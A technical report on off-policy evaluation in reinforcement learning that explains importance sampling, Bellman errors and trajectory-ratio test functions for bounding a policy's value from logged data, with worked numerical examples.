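# Importance-sampling test functions for bounding a policy's value from logged data

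## Logged data, probability ratios and the Bellman equation

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one decision rule would perform, using only records collected under another. It is part of reinforcement learning, the study of sequences of decisions in which each choice affects both the immediate reward and the situation the next choice is made in. For example, a hospital might use years of treatment records to estimate how patients would fare under a new dosing rule.

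The obvious way to find out how well a new rule performs is to run it. In games, a simulator makes this easy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education usually have no such simulator, because people are part of the environment and their psychology and biology are hard to model accurately. The rule then has to be tried on real patients or users. For a policy learned from hospital records, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, asks for a certificate, with a stated degree of confidence, that it improves on the status quo before anyone deploys it. This requires more than a good estimate. Like earlier work, *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) evaluates its estimates by mean squared error, which measures how far off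 they are on average. Someone deciding whether to deploy the new rule also needs lower and upper limits on its performance, and grounds for trusting them.

### States, policies and value

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the system is in a state $s_t$ (a patient's vital signs, for instance), the decision-maker takes an action $a_t$, a reward $r_t$ follows, and the system moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The probability of each new state, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, depends only on the current state and action. An analyst who has only the logs does not know these transition probabilities.

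A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, call the policy that generated the data the behaviour policy ($b$ here) and the policy being evaluated the target policy ($\pi$). A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of the process, and the horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in it. Jiang and Xie model every trajectory as entering a zero-reward final state after at most $H$ decisions, so that the formulas for endless processes also apply to a treatment programme that stops.

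The value of the target policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the process starts from its usual distribution of first states and follows $\pi$ throughout:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

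Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ if the first action is $a$ and the target policy makes every later choice. Writing $Q(s,\pi)$ for the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions in $s$, the value is the mean of $Q^\pi(s_0,\pi)$ over starting states. The discounted visit frequency

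$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr{}_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

measures how often the target policy arrives at a state and takes a given action there, with early visits counting for more. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to one. An equivalent picture is a run that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$: $d_\pi$ is then the distribution of the last state-action pair before the stop.

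### Importance sampling

Start with a single decision. The logs give the average reward under $b$, and the analyst wants the average under $\pi$. Multiplying and dividing by $b(a)$ changes nothing in the sum:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a b(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\, r(a) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\, r(a)\right].$$

The mean reward under the target policy equals a weighted mean under the behaviour policy, where the weight is the one-step ratio $w = \pi(a)/b(a)$. An action gets more weight when the target policy takes it more often than the behaviour policy does. Statisticians used this method, called importance sampling, long before it reached reinforcement learning.

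This report uses a recurring example with two actions in every state. The behaviour policy takes each action with probability 0.5, while the target policy takes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Precup and colleagues used these same probabilities in an experiment on 100 randomly built decision processes. The one-step ratio is 1.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. Its mean under the behaviour policy is $0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$, and its mean square is $0.5 \times 2.56 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 1.36$. If the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, the average logged reward is 0.5. Weighting each reward by its ratio changes the average to $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 = 0.8$, which is the target policy's average reward.

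For a whole trajectory $\tau$ the same step needs the probability of the entire sequence. Under the target policy, with $p_0$ for the distribution of first states, it is

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The probability under the behaviour policy has the same form, with $b$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other removes $p_0$ and every transition probability, since a patient in a given state responds to a given dose in the same way whichever policy chose it. What remains is the trajectory ratio, the product of the one-step ratios:

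$$\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_b(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)} = w_0 w_1 \cdots w_{H-1}.$$

This cancellation is the whole attraction of the method. The analyst has no model of the patient and needs none. Multiplying each logged trajectory's discounted rewards by its trajectory ratio and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of $V^\pi$:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_b\left[w_0 w_1 \cdots w_{H-1} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

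A reward at step $t$ cannot depend on actions taken after it, so some of these factors are superfluous. Given the history so far, the next one-step ratio has mean $\sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s)/b(a \mid s) = 1$, and the same holds for every ratio after it. Each reward therefore needs only the ratios up to its own step. This gives the per-decision form that Precup and colleagues introduced:

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, w_0 w_1 \cdots w_t\, r_t\right].$$

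Both identities hold on average over all the logs that the behaviour policy might have produced, so the estimate from a single log can be far from the true value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists every weight for a log of twelve trajectories, each with four decisions about whether to keep or replace an engine. The behaviour policy chooses either action with equal probability. The target policy always keeps a low-mileage engine and always replaces a high-mileage one, so each one-step ratio is 2 if the logged action matches the target policy's and 0 otherwise. Only one trajectory matches at all four steps, so it has a weight of 16 and the other eleven have a weight of zero. The resulting estimate is 2.97, while the exact value is 2.05. The per-decision form, which can still use the early steps of some of the other trajectories, gives 1.84.

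### What the identity requires

The target policy must never take an action that the behaviour policy never takes in the same state. If $b(a \mid s) = 0$ while $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$, the ratio is infinite, and the logs contain nothing to reweight. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, describe a finite ratio as a necessary condition for every method of this family. Precup and colleagues require the behaviour policy to give every action a positive probability in every state, a stronger condition that allows any target policy. The finite-ratio condition concerns overlap, the degree to which the data contain what the target policy would do. Overlap can be weak even when the condition holds, because a behaviour probability of one in a million satisfies it and yields a ratio of up to a million.

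The analyst must also know the behaviour probabilities, which can be recorded when a computer randomises the actions. In the first HeartSteps trial, which Rawat discusses, participants were sent a suggestion to be active with probability 0.6 at each of five times a day over 42 days, whenever they were available, so every denominator is known exactly. The probabilities are harder to obtain when people chose the actions by judgement. In STAR\*D, a large trial of depression treatments, the specific drugs were randomised within each patient's stated preference, but the choice between switching treatment and adding to it was not. Evaluating a policy for that choice requires estimating the denominators, and errors in them carry over into the weights.

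Known probabilities help only if the recorded state contains whatever affected both the behaviour policy's choice and the later outcome. Rawat shows this in a simulation modelled on Fast Track, a programme that sends family counsellors to the homes of children with behavioural problems. Families in greater need receive more visits and also tend to have worse outcomes. If an analyst regresses the outcome on the number of visits and leaves out need, visits appear harmful and the best policy appears to be no visits. In the simulation, however, extra visits benefit the families in greatest need, and never visiting achieves only 81 per cent of the best policy's value. Importance sampling is open to the same error if the analyst cannot see the family's need, because the probabilities in the denominator are then not conditioned on it.

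### The Bellman error

Importance sampling uses logged rewards and ignores most of the structure of the problem. The Bellman equation supplies a different handle on the value. It says that the Q-function of the target policy equals the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of wherever the process goes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',\pi) \mid s,a\right].$$

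Here $r(s,a)$ is the mean reward and $s'$ the next state. An analyst can put forward any candidate function $Q$ and ask how badly it fails this equation. The size of the failure at a state-action pair is the Bellman error. In the notation of Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it is

$$(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',\pi) \mid s,a\right].$$

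The expectation runs over next states, so the analyst cannot compute it without the transition probabilities. Each logged step does contain one next state drawn from the right distribution, and putting it in gives the temporal-difference error:

$$(\delta^\pi Q)(s,a,r,s') = Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q(s',\pi).$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta^\pi Q$ is a noisy but unbiased one-sample estimate of the Bellman error given $s$ and $a$, so averages of temporal-difference errors estimate averages of Bellman errors without bias. The mean of $(\delta^\pi Q)^2$, however, is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the noise, and the logs seldom contain a second draw from the same state and action that could separate the two. This is a good reason to build a method on weighted averages of temporal-difference errors rather than on their squares.

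What makes these averages useful is an exact link to the value. For any bounded candidate $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,\pi)\right] - V^\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}\left[(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s,a)\right].$$

The left side is the candidate's error in the starting value. The right side is the candidate's average Bellman error over the pairs that the target policy visits, divided by one minus the discount factor.

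The proof is short. Let the process run under the target policy and take the mean Bellman error at step $t$. Because the next action also comes from $\pi$, the mean of $Q(s_{t+1},\pi)$ is the mean of $Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_t\right] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right].$$

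We multiply by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps. The last term at step $t$ cancels the first term at step $t+1$, and the terms far out vanish because $Q$ is bounded and $\gamma^t$ shrinks to zero. This leaves the first term at step 0, $\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,\pi)]$, and the discounted reward terms, which sum to $-V^\pi$. On the left, by the definition of $d_\pi$, the discounted sum of mean Bellman errors equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average Bellman error under $d_\pi$.

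The candidate can be far from the truth and violate the Bellman equation at every state-action pair, yet still give the right value, provided its Bellman errors average to zero over the pairs the target policy visits. But even a small average error can matter. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 0.01 shifts the value by 1.

### Why the logs need a test function

The identity requires an average under $d_\pi$, but the logs give averages under their own distribution of state-action pairs, $\mu$. In the running example, there is one state, to which the process always returns, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The target policy's average reward is 0.8 per step, so its value is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. A candidate that equals 5 everywhere has a Bellman error of $5 - 1 - 4.5 = -0.5$ at the first action and $5 - 0 - 4.5 = 0.5$ at the second. The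 logs contain the two actions equally often, so the candidate's average Bellman error in the logs is zero, even though the true value is 8.

The candidate passes, but its value of 5 is the behaviour policy's value and is wrong by 3. Weighting each logged step by its one-step ratio gives $0.5 \times 1.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.3$, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ gives the exact error, $-3$.

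A test function is a weighting of this kind. It assigns a number $f$ to each logged transition, and the analyst requires the weighted average of the Bellman errors to be near zero. Zanette and Wainwright prefer such averages to the full Bellman equation because a limited dataset cannot settle whether the equation holds at every pair in a large state space. With a suitable set of test functions, an analyst can keep every candidate that passes and read off the lowest and highest values among them. By the evaluation-error identity, the ideal weight is the visit-frequency ratio $d_\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, since

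$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s,a)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\left[(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s,a)\right].$$

Weighting cannot make up for missing data. Rawat gives a version of the engine problem in which the target policy replaces high-mileage engines, but the logs omit that state-action pair, one of the four. Setting the candidate's value ten units too high at the missing pair and solving the Bellman equation at the other three produces a function with no Bellman error anywhere in the data. But its values at those three pairs are too high by 7.4 to 9.0, when the true values are about 4 to 5. All of the Bellman error is at the missing pair, where the visit-frequency ratio is infinite and every test function on the logs gives a weight of zero.

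Even with good overlap, the one-step ratio is not enough when there is more than one state, because it corrects the choice of action in a logged state but not how often the logs reach that state. The visit-frequency ratio corrects both, but it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the analyst would have to estimate it. The product of one-step ratios from the start of the trajectory to the logged step also corrects both, and it uses only action probabilities that the analyst already knows. However, its variance grows with the number of steps. In the running example, each further step multiplies the mean square of the weight by 1.36.

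## A test function made from a whole trajectory's probability ratio

Zanette and Wainwright show how to use the product of one-step ratios as a test function, and how to turn any set of test functions into an interval for the target policy's value.

### From test functions to an interval

The analyst starts with $n$ logged records, a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate Q-functions and a class $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions. Each record holds a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward, a next state and an optional identifier $o$ for side information, such as the earlier part of the trajectory. The test functions take values between $-1$ and $1$ and may depend on $s$, $a$ and $o$. Zanette and Wainwright also assume that rewards and true Q-values are scaled to have absolute value at most 1.

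Write $f_i$ for the value of the test function at record $i$, and $\delta_i(Q)$ for the candidate's temporal-difference error there. The analyst keeps the candidates in the confidence set

$$\widehat{\mathcal{C}} = \left\{ Q \in \mathcal{Q} : \; \frac{\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i\, \delta_i(Q)\right|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i^2 + \lambda}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}} \;\text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F} \right\}.$$

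The numerator is the weighted average that should be near zero. Even the true Q-function seldom makes it exactly zero, because logged rewards and next states are random. The condition is therefore an inequality with a tolerance that shrinks as the log grows. The parameter $\rho$ sets how conservative the condition is.

Zanette and Wainwright call the division by the size of $f$ self-normalisation. If the temporal-difference errors are at most one in size, an average of $n$ independent terms $f_i \delta_i$ typically differs from its mean by at most about $\sqrt{\overline{f^2}/n}$, where the bar denotes an average over the log. The fraction therefore measures each violation relative to its noise. Multiplying $f$ by a constant scales the numerator and the noise equally, so apart from the effect of $\lambda$, it neither tightens nor loosens the constraint.

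The regularisation parameter $\lambda$ handles test functions that are close to zero on nearly all the data. If $f$ is zero on every record, the fraction would be 0/0 without $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ it is zero, so every candidate passes and the test function has no effect. The usual choice is $\lambda = \rho/n$, up to a constant. Standard bounds on the error of an average include a noise term and a smaller term for rare large values. That smaller term is of order $\rho/n$, which equals $\sqrt{\rho/n}\,\sqrt{\lambda}$ when $\lambda = \rho/n$.

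The interval runs from the lowest to the highest starting value in the set:

$$\widehat{V}_{\min} = \min_{Q \in \widehat{\mathcal{C}}} \mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,\pi)], \qquad \widehat{V}_{\max} = \max_{Q \in \widehat{\mathcal{C}}} \mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,\pi)].$$

When the candidates are linear in known features of the state and action, each end of the interval is the solution of a quadratic program. The program has two linear constraints per test function and one limit on the size of the coefficients, so a computer can solve it quickly for a moderate number of test functions.

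### Why the interval contains the value

The guarantee depends on an assumption about the candidates, called weak realisability. The class must contain some $Q_\star$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f\, \mathcal{B}^\pi Q_\star] = 0 \;\text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\mathcal{B}^\pi Q_\star] = 0.$$

By the identity linking Bellman errors to the value, the equation on the right means that $Q_\star$ has the correct starting value, though it may be wrong everywhere else. The true Q-function satisfies all the equations, so a class that contains it is enough, but a much less expressive class may also be enough.

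Theorem 1 of Zanette and Wainwright covers independent records and finite classes. It sets

$$\rho = c\left[\log\big(|\mathcal{F}|\,|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{Q}|\big) + \log(1/\alpha)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under evaluation, $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of failure and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Under weak realisability, the interval then contains $V^\pi$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for all the policies at once.

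The proof compares $\widehat{\mathcal{C}}$ with two sets that have exact expectations in place of the logged averages. One contains only the candidates whose weighted Bellman errors are exactly zero. The other, written $\mathcal{C}$, allows a tolerance of $\sqrt{4\rho/n}$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the logged set contains every exact solution and lies inside $\mathcal{C}$. Since $Q_\star$ is an exact solution, it is in the logged set, and its starting value $V^\pi$ must lie between the minimum and the maximum. Every other surviving candidate is in $\mathcal{C}$, so its error in the starting value is at most

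$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{C}} \left|\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\mathcal{B}^\pi Q]\right|.$$

This also limits how far each end of the interval can be from the policy's true value. The bound on the width does not need weak realisability, but coverage (the probability that the interval contains the true value) does. If weak realisability fails, the interval can therefore be narrow and still miss the true value.

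If the logs came from the target policy itself, the constant test function $f = 1$ would directly control the average Bellman error that matters, and the width would be at most $2\sqrt{1+\lambda}\,\sqrt{\rho/n}\,/(1-\gamma)$. Here and below, $\rho$ absorbs the factor 4, as it does in the paper. For other logs, Zanette and Wainwright define the off-policy cost coefficient

$$K = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\mathcal{B}^\pi Q]\right)^2}{(1+\lambda)\,\rho/n}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \widehat{V}_{\max} - \widehat{V}_{\min} \le \frac{2\sqrt{1+\lambda}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{K\rho}{n}}.$$

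The coefficient multiplies the squared width, so $K = 100$ makes the bound ten times wider. Keeping the same width would take about 100 times as many records.

### The trajectory ratio and its cost

Let $t$ be the step at which a record occurs, and let the identifier $o$ hold the trajectory up to and including the logged action. Write $W = w_0 w_1 \cdots w_t$ for the product of the one-step ratios in it, and $W_{\max}$ for the largest value this product can take. The test function is

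$$f_\pi(s,a,o) = \frac{W}{W_{\max}}.$$

Dividing by the maximum keeps $f_\pi$ at or below 1. The identifier is necessary because two trajectories can reach the same state and action with very different products. Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2020) point out in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* that one can treat the whole history as the state, and the product is then the visit-frequency ratio of that enlarged process.

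The calculation assumes that the logged pairs follow the behaviour policy's discounted visit frequency. An analyst with complete trajectories can arrange this by drawing a step $t$ from each one with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and keeping only the record at that step. The sample size $n$ is then the number of trajectories. Successive steps of one trajectory share most of their history, so treating them all as independent would overstate the evidence.

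Lemma 8 of Zanette and Wainwright bounds $K$ for this test function. The proof begins by averaging over the stopping step:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f_\pi\, \mathcal{B}^\pi Q] = \frac{1}{W_{\max}} \sum_{t\ge 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_b\left[w_0 \cdots w_t\, (\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The product $w_0 \cdots w_t$ turns each expectation under the behaviour policy into one under the target policy. The discounted sum is then the average under $d_\pi$, which gives

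$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f_\pi\, \mathcal{B}^\pi Q] = \frac{1}{W_{\max}}\, \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\mathcal{B}^\pi Q].$$

So a constraint on logged data is, up to a known factor, a constraint on the target policy's average Bellman error. For any candidate in $\mathcal{C}$, substituting this into the constraint and squaring both sides yields

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\mathcal{B}^\pi Q]\right)^2 \le \frac{\rho}{n}\left(W_{\max}^2\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f_\pi^2] + \lambda W_{\max}^2\right).$$

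It remains to bound the mean square of the test function. One of the two factors of $W$ in $W^2$ can change the distribution from the behaviour policy to the target policy, leaving a single factor that is at most $W_{\max}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f_\pi^2] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2]}{W_{\max}^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]}{W_{\max}^2} \le \frac{1}{W_{\max}}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]$ is the mean product when the target policy generates the trajectories. Dividing the squared constraint by $(1+\lambda)\rho/n$ completes the proof:

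$$K \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] + \lambda W_{\max}^2}{1+\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{W_{\max}\,(1+\lambda W_{\max})}{1+\lambda}.$$

The expression on the right is the one at the end of Zanette and Wainwright's proof. The middle one is sharper, and it needs only the steps already in the proof: stop before replacing the mean squared ratio by the maximum. (Their result for visit-frequency ratios keeps the mean square in the same way.)

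The statement of the lemma puts a square root over the right-hand expression, and the conference supplement of Zanette and Wainwright repeats this, but the proof bounds $K$ by the expression without the root. The square root enters only later, when $K$ goes into the width. A reader who applies both roots would expect intervals that grow with the fourth root of $W_{\max}$ instead of the square root.

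The same calculation shows that when the trajectory ratio is the only test function, its population constraint is zero exactly when the candidate's average Bellman error under $d_\pi$ is zero. The two conditions of weak realisability then become one, which any candidate with the correct starting value satisfies. Uehara and colleagues similarly observe that a constant candidate is enough when the true visit-frequency ratio is the only test function.

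### Two known estimates

With such simple candidates, the constraint has a solution in closed form. Suppose every candidate is a constant, $Q(s,a) = c$. Its temporal-difference error at record $i$ is $c - r_i - \gamma c = (1-\gamma)c - r_i$. Setting the weighted average exactly to zero gives

$$\sum_i W_i\left[(1-\gamma)c - r_i\right] = 0, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \hat{c} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{\sum_i W_i r_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

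The factor $W_{\max}$ cancels, leaving self-normalised importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call it weighted importance sampling and describe it as a biased estimate that converges to the right answer and has lower variance than ordinary importance sampling. Their step-by-step version divides by a separate average weight at each step, whereas the formula above pools all the steps.

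In the running example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose the log contains three runs that all stopped at their second decision. One took the first action twice, one took the first and then the second, and one took the second and then the first. Their weights are $1.6^2 = 2.56$, 0.64 and 0.64, and their last rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Ordinary importance sampling gives $(3.2/3)/0.1 = 10.7$, although no policy can earn more than 10. The self-normalised estimate is $(3.2/3.84)/0.1 = 8.3$, and the true value is 8. The self-normalised estimate always stays within the possible range because it is a weighted average of logged rewards divided by $1-\gamma$.

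Now let the candidates be a fixed function plus a constant, $Q(s,a) = q(s,a) + c$, where $q$ is an existing guess at the Q-function. Solving the constraint for $c$ and adding the starting value of $q$ gives

$$\hat{V} = \mathbb{E}[q(s_0,\pi)] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{\sum_i W_i \left[r_i + \gamma q(s'_i,\pi) - q(s_i,a_i)\right]}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

This is a doubly robust estimate with self-normalised weights. It starts from the value that $q$ implies and adds a weighted average of the errors $q$ makes on the log. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in $q$ as the log grows. If $q$ is the true Q-function, the bracketed terms average to zero given the state and action, so even wrong weights add no systematic error. Jiang and Li build their estimate recursively, one decision at a time, but expanding the recursion gives the same sum with ordinary weights. They require $q$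 to be independent of the records in the correction, and suggest splitting the log in two when no other data are available.

In the running example, the true Q-values are 8.2 for the first action and 7.2 for the second. With these as $q$, the bracket is $1 + 0.9 \times 8 - 8.2 = 0$ after the first action and $0 + 0.9 \times 8 - 7.2 = 0$ after the second, so every log gives an estimate of exactly 8. This happens only because the rewards and transitions are deterministic. Jiang and Li prove that when they are random, their estimate can have a large variance even with a perfect $q$.

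One might expect a good $q$ to narrow the confidence interval as well. For these candidates it does not. Solving the inequality for $c$ gives an interval centred on $\hat{V}$ that extends on each side by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\; \frac{\sqrt{\overline{W^2} + \lambda W_{\max}^2}}{\overline{W}}.$$

This expression does not depend on $q$, because the confidence set's measure of noise depends on the size of the weights but not on the size of the temporal-difference errors. A better $q$ moves the centre closer to the truth but does not reduce the width. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the expression becomes $\sqrt{\rho/n_{\text{eff}}}\,/(1-\gamma)$, where $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_i W_i)^2 / \sum_i W_i^2$ is the usual formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative.

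### The width after ten decisions

In the running example with a horizon of $H = 10$, the process stays in a final state with zero reward after ten steps. The discount factor is 0.9, so the largest possible value is $(1-0.9^{10})/0.1 = 6.51$. The target policy's value is 80 per cent of that, or 5.21, and the behaviour policy's is 50 per cent, or 3.26. The largest product of ratios is $W_{\max} = 1.6^{10} \approx 110$.

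The product after ten decisions has mean square $1.36^{10} \approx 21.6$. Earlier steps have smaller mean squares, so 21.6 is an upper bound for every record. The mean square averaged over the random stopping step is 11.5, with stops after the tenth decision counted in the final state. Most records have almost no influence. For example, a run with five of each action has a product of 0.11, which makes the test function about 0.001.

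Set all unspecified constants to one. With one policy, one test function, about 1,100 candidates and a failure probability of 0.05, $\rho = \ln 1100 + \ln 20 \approx 10$, and $\lambda = 10/n$. After conversion back to the original reward scale, the bound on the width is

$$\frac{2 \times 6.51}{0.1}\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{n}\left(M + \lambda W_{\max}^2\right)},$$

where $M$ is whichever measure of the squared weights the analyst uses. The last row of the table gives the corresponding bound for logs from the target policy itself.

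| Measure of the squared weights, $M$ | 100,000 trajectories | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum product, 110 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Mean square at the tenth decision, 21.6 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Mean square over stopping steps, 11.5 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Target policy's own data | 1.3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The possible values span only 6.51, so the bound based on the maximum is useless with 100,000 trajectories. To show that the target policy beats the behaviour policy, the lower end of the bound must be above 3.26. This lower end can lie half the width below the true value, so the bound guarantees the result only if the width is less than 3.9. With a million trajectories, the bound based on the mean square of 21.6 gives this guarantee, but the bound based on the maximum of 110 narrowly fails to.

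The example also confirms that the root in the statement of Lemma 8 is a slip. If the class contains every constant in the possible range, some of them meet the constraint with equality, so $K$ equals the middle expression of the bound, which is 11.6 for a million trajectories. The version with the root would limit $K$ to 10.5.

Used alone, this test function does not improve on ordinary importance sampling. If no one-step ratio exceeds $C$, Jiang and Xie bound the error of the ordinary estimate, up to a constant, by

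$$V_{\text{largest}}\sqrt{\frac{C^H}{n}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}},$$

where $V_{\text{largest}}$ is the largest possible value. They too use the fact that the mean square of the weights is at most their maximum. In the running example $C^H$ is exactly $W_{\max}$, so both bounds grow in the same way. But the interval from the confidence set has an additional factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. Its tolerance allows for temporal-difference errors of size one, while on the same scale those of the constant candidates are at most about 0.15. The reason to put the ratio into a confidence set must therefore be the other constraints and candidates that the set can hold.

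### Trajectories without a fixed end

Lemma 8 is vacuous for processes that can continue indefinitely. The stopping step then has no upper limit, so the product of ratios is usually unbounded too, unless the two policies always agree. When it is unbounded, $W_{\max}$ is infinite and the test function is zero everywhere. The analyst therefore has to cut the trajectories at some horizon. Jiang and Li recommend a horizon of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, as do Jiang and Xie, because discounting makes later rewards small.

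How large this horizon must be depends on the error the analyst accepts. Ignoring all rewards from step $H$ onwards loses at most a fraction $\gamma^H$ of the largest possible value. For a loss of one per cent at $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 decisions are enough, and $1.6^{44}$ is already about $10^9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the requirement is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \approx 458,$$

and the largest product is $1.6^{458} \approx 3 \times 10^{93}$. Even the mean square of the full product, $1.36^{458}$, is about $10^{61}$. No log could make up for such a coefficient. Cutting at ten decisions instead would keep $W_{\max}$ at 110, but the omitted rewards could then account for 90 per cent of the largest possible value. If rewards cannot be negative, the lower end of the interval stays valid after a cut, while the upper end must rise by the largest amount the omitted rewards could add.

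Regularisation removes most of the sharper bound's advantage for long trajectories. In the running example, each decision multiplies $W_{\max}^2$ by 2.56 but the mean square by only 1.36, so the term $\lambda W_{\max}^2$ eventually dominates the sharper bound. Because $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$ and the squared width divides the term by $n$ again, the term contributes an amount proportional to $W_{\max}^2/n^2$ to the squared width. To keep the interval narrow, the number of records $n$ must therefore grow in proportion to $W_{\max}$, as it must for the bound based on the maximum.

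The lemma remains useful over long horizons if the target policy stays very close to the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie note that the product of the ratios stays bounded when the largest one-step ratio is $1 + O(1/H)$. For example, if the largest ratio is 1.01, the product over 458 decisions is at most about 95, which is less than the running example reaches in ten decisions.

### Adding other test functions

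A confidence set can include constraints from several sources. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the union of classes $\mathcal{F}_1, \dots, \mathcal{F}_M$, a candidate must pass the tests in all of them, so the set for the union is the intersection of the separate sets. The maximum in the definition of $K$ then runs over fewer candidates. This proves Lemma 3 of Zanette and Wainwright:

$$K(\mathcal{F}) \le \min_m K(\mathcal{F}_m).$$

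The analyst gets the smallest coefficient without knowing in advance which class will provide it. But the comparison assumes a common $\rho$, and $\rho$ grows with the logarithm of the total number of test functions. Doubling their number adds only 0.7. Zanette and Wainwright's own union adds more because it joins the trajectory ratio to all differences $Q - Q'$ between candidates. With 1,100 candidates, there can be about 1.2 million such differences, which raises $\rho$ from 10 to 24. If the trajectory ratio still gives the smallest coefficient, the interval is about 55 per cent wider than with that test function alone.

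The differences are useful when the class of candidates satisfies Bellman closure, meaning that for every candidate $Q$, the function $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',\pi) \mid s,a]$ is also in the class. The Bellman error of each candidate is then itself a difference between two candidates, so the test functions can detect it wherever the logs contain data. $K$ is then at most a constant times the largest visit-frequency ratio, which can be far smaller than a product over the whole trajectory. The union in Lemma 8 is useful to an analyst who suspects that closure holds but does not want to rely on it, because if closure fails, $K$ is still no larger than the bound from importance sampling.

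That fallback protects the interval's width but not its coverage, because weak realisability must now hold for the whole union. One candidate must have the correct starting value and also satisfy every added constraint. Constant candidates can be enough when the trajectory ratio is the only test function, but they may fail once a second is added.

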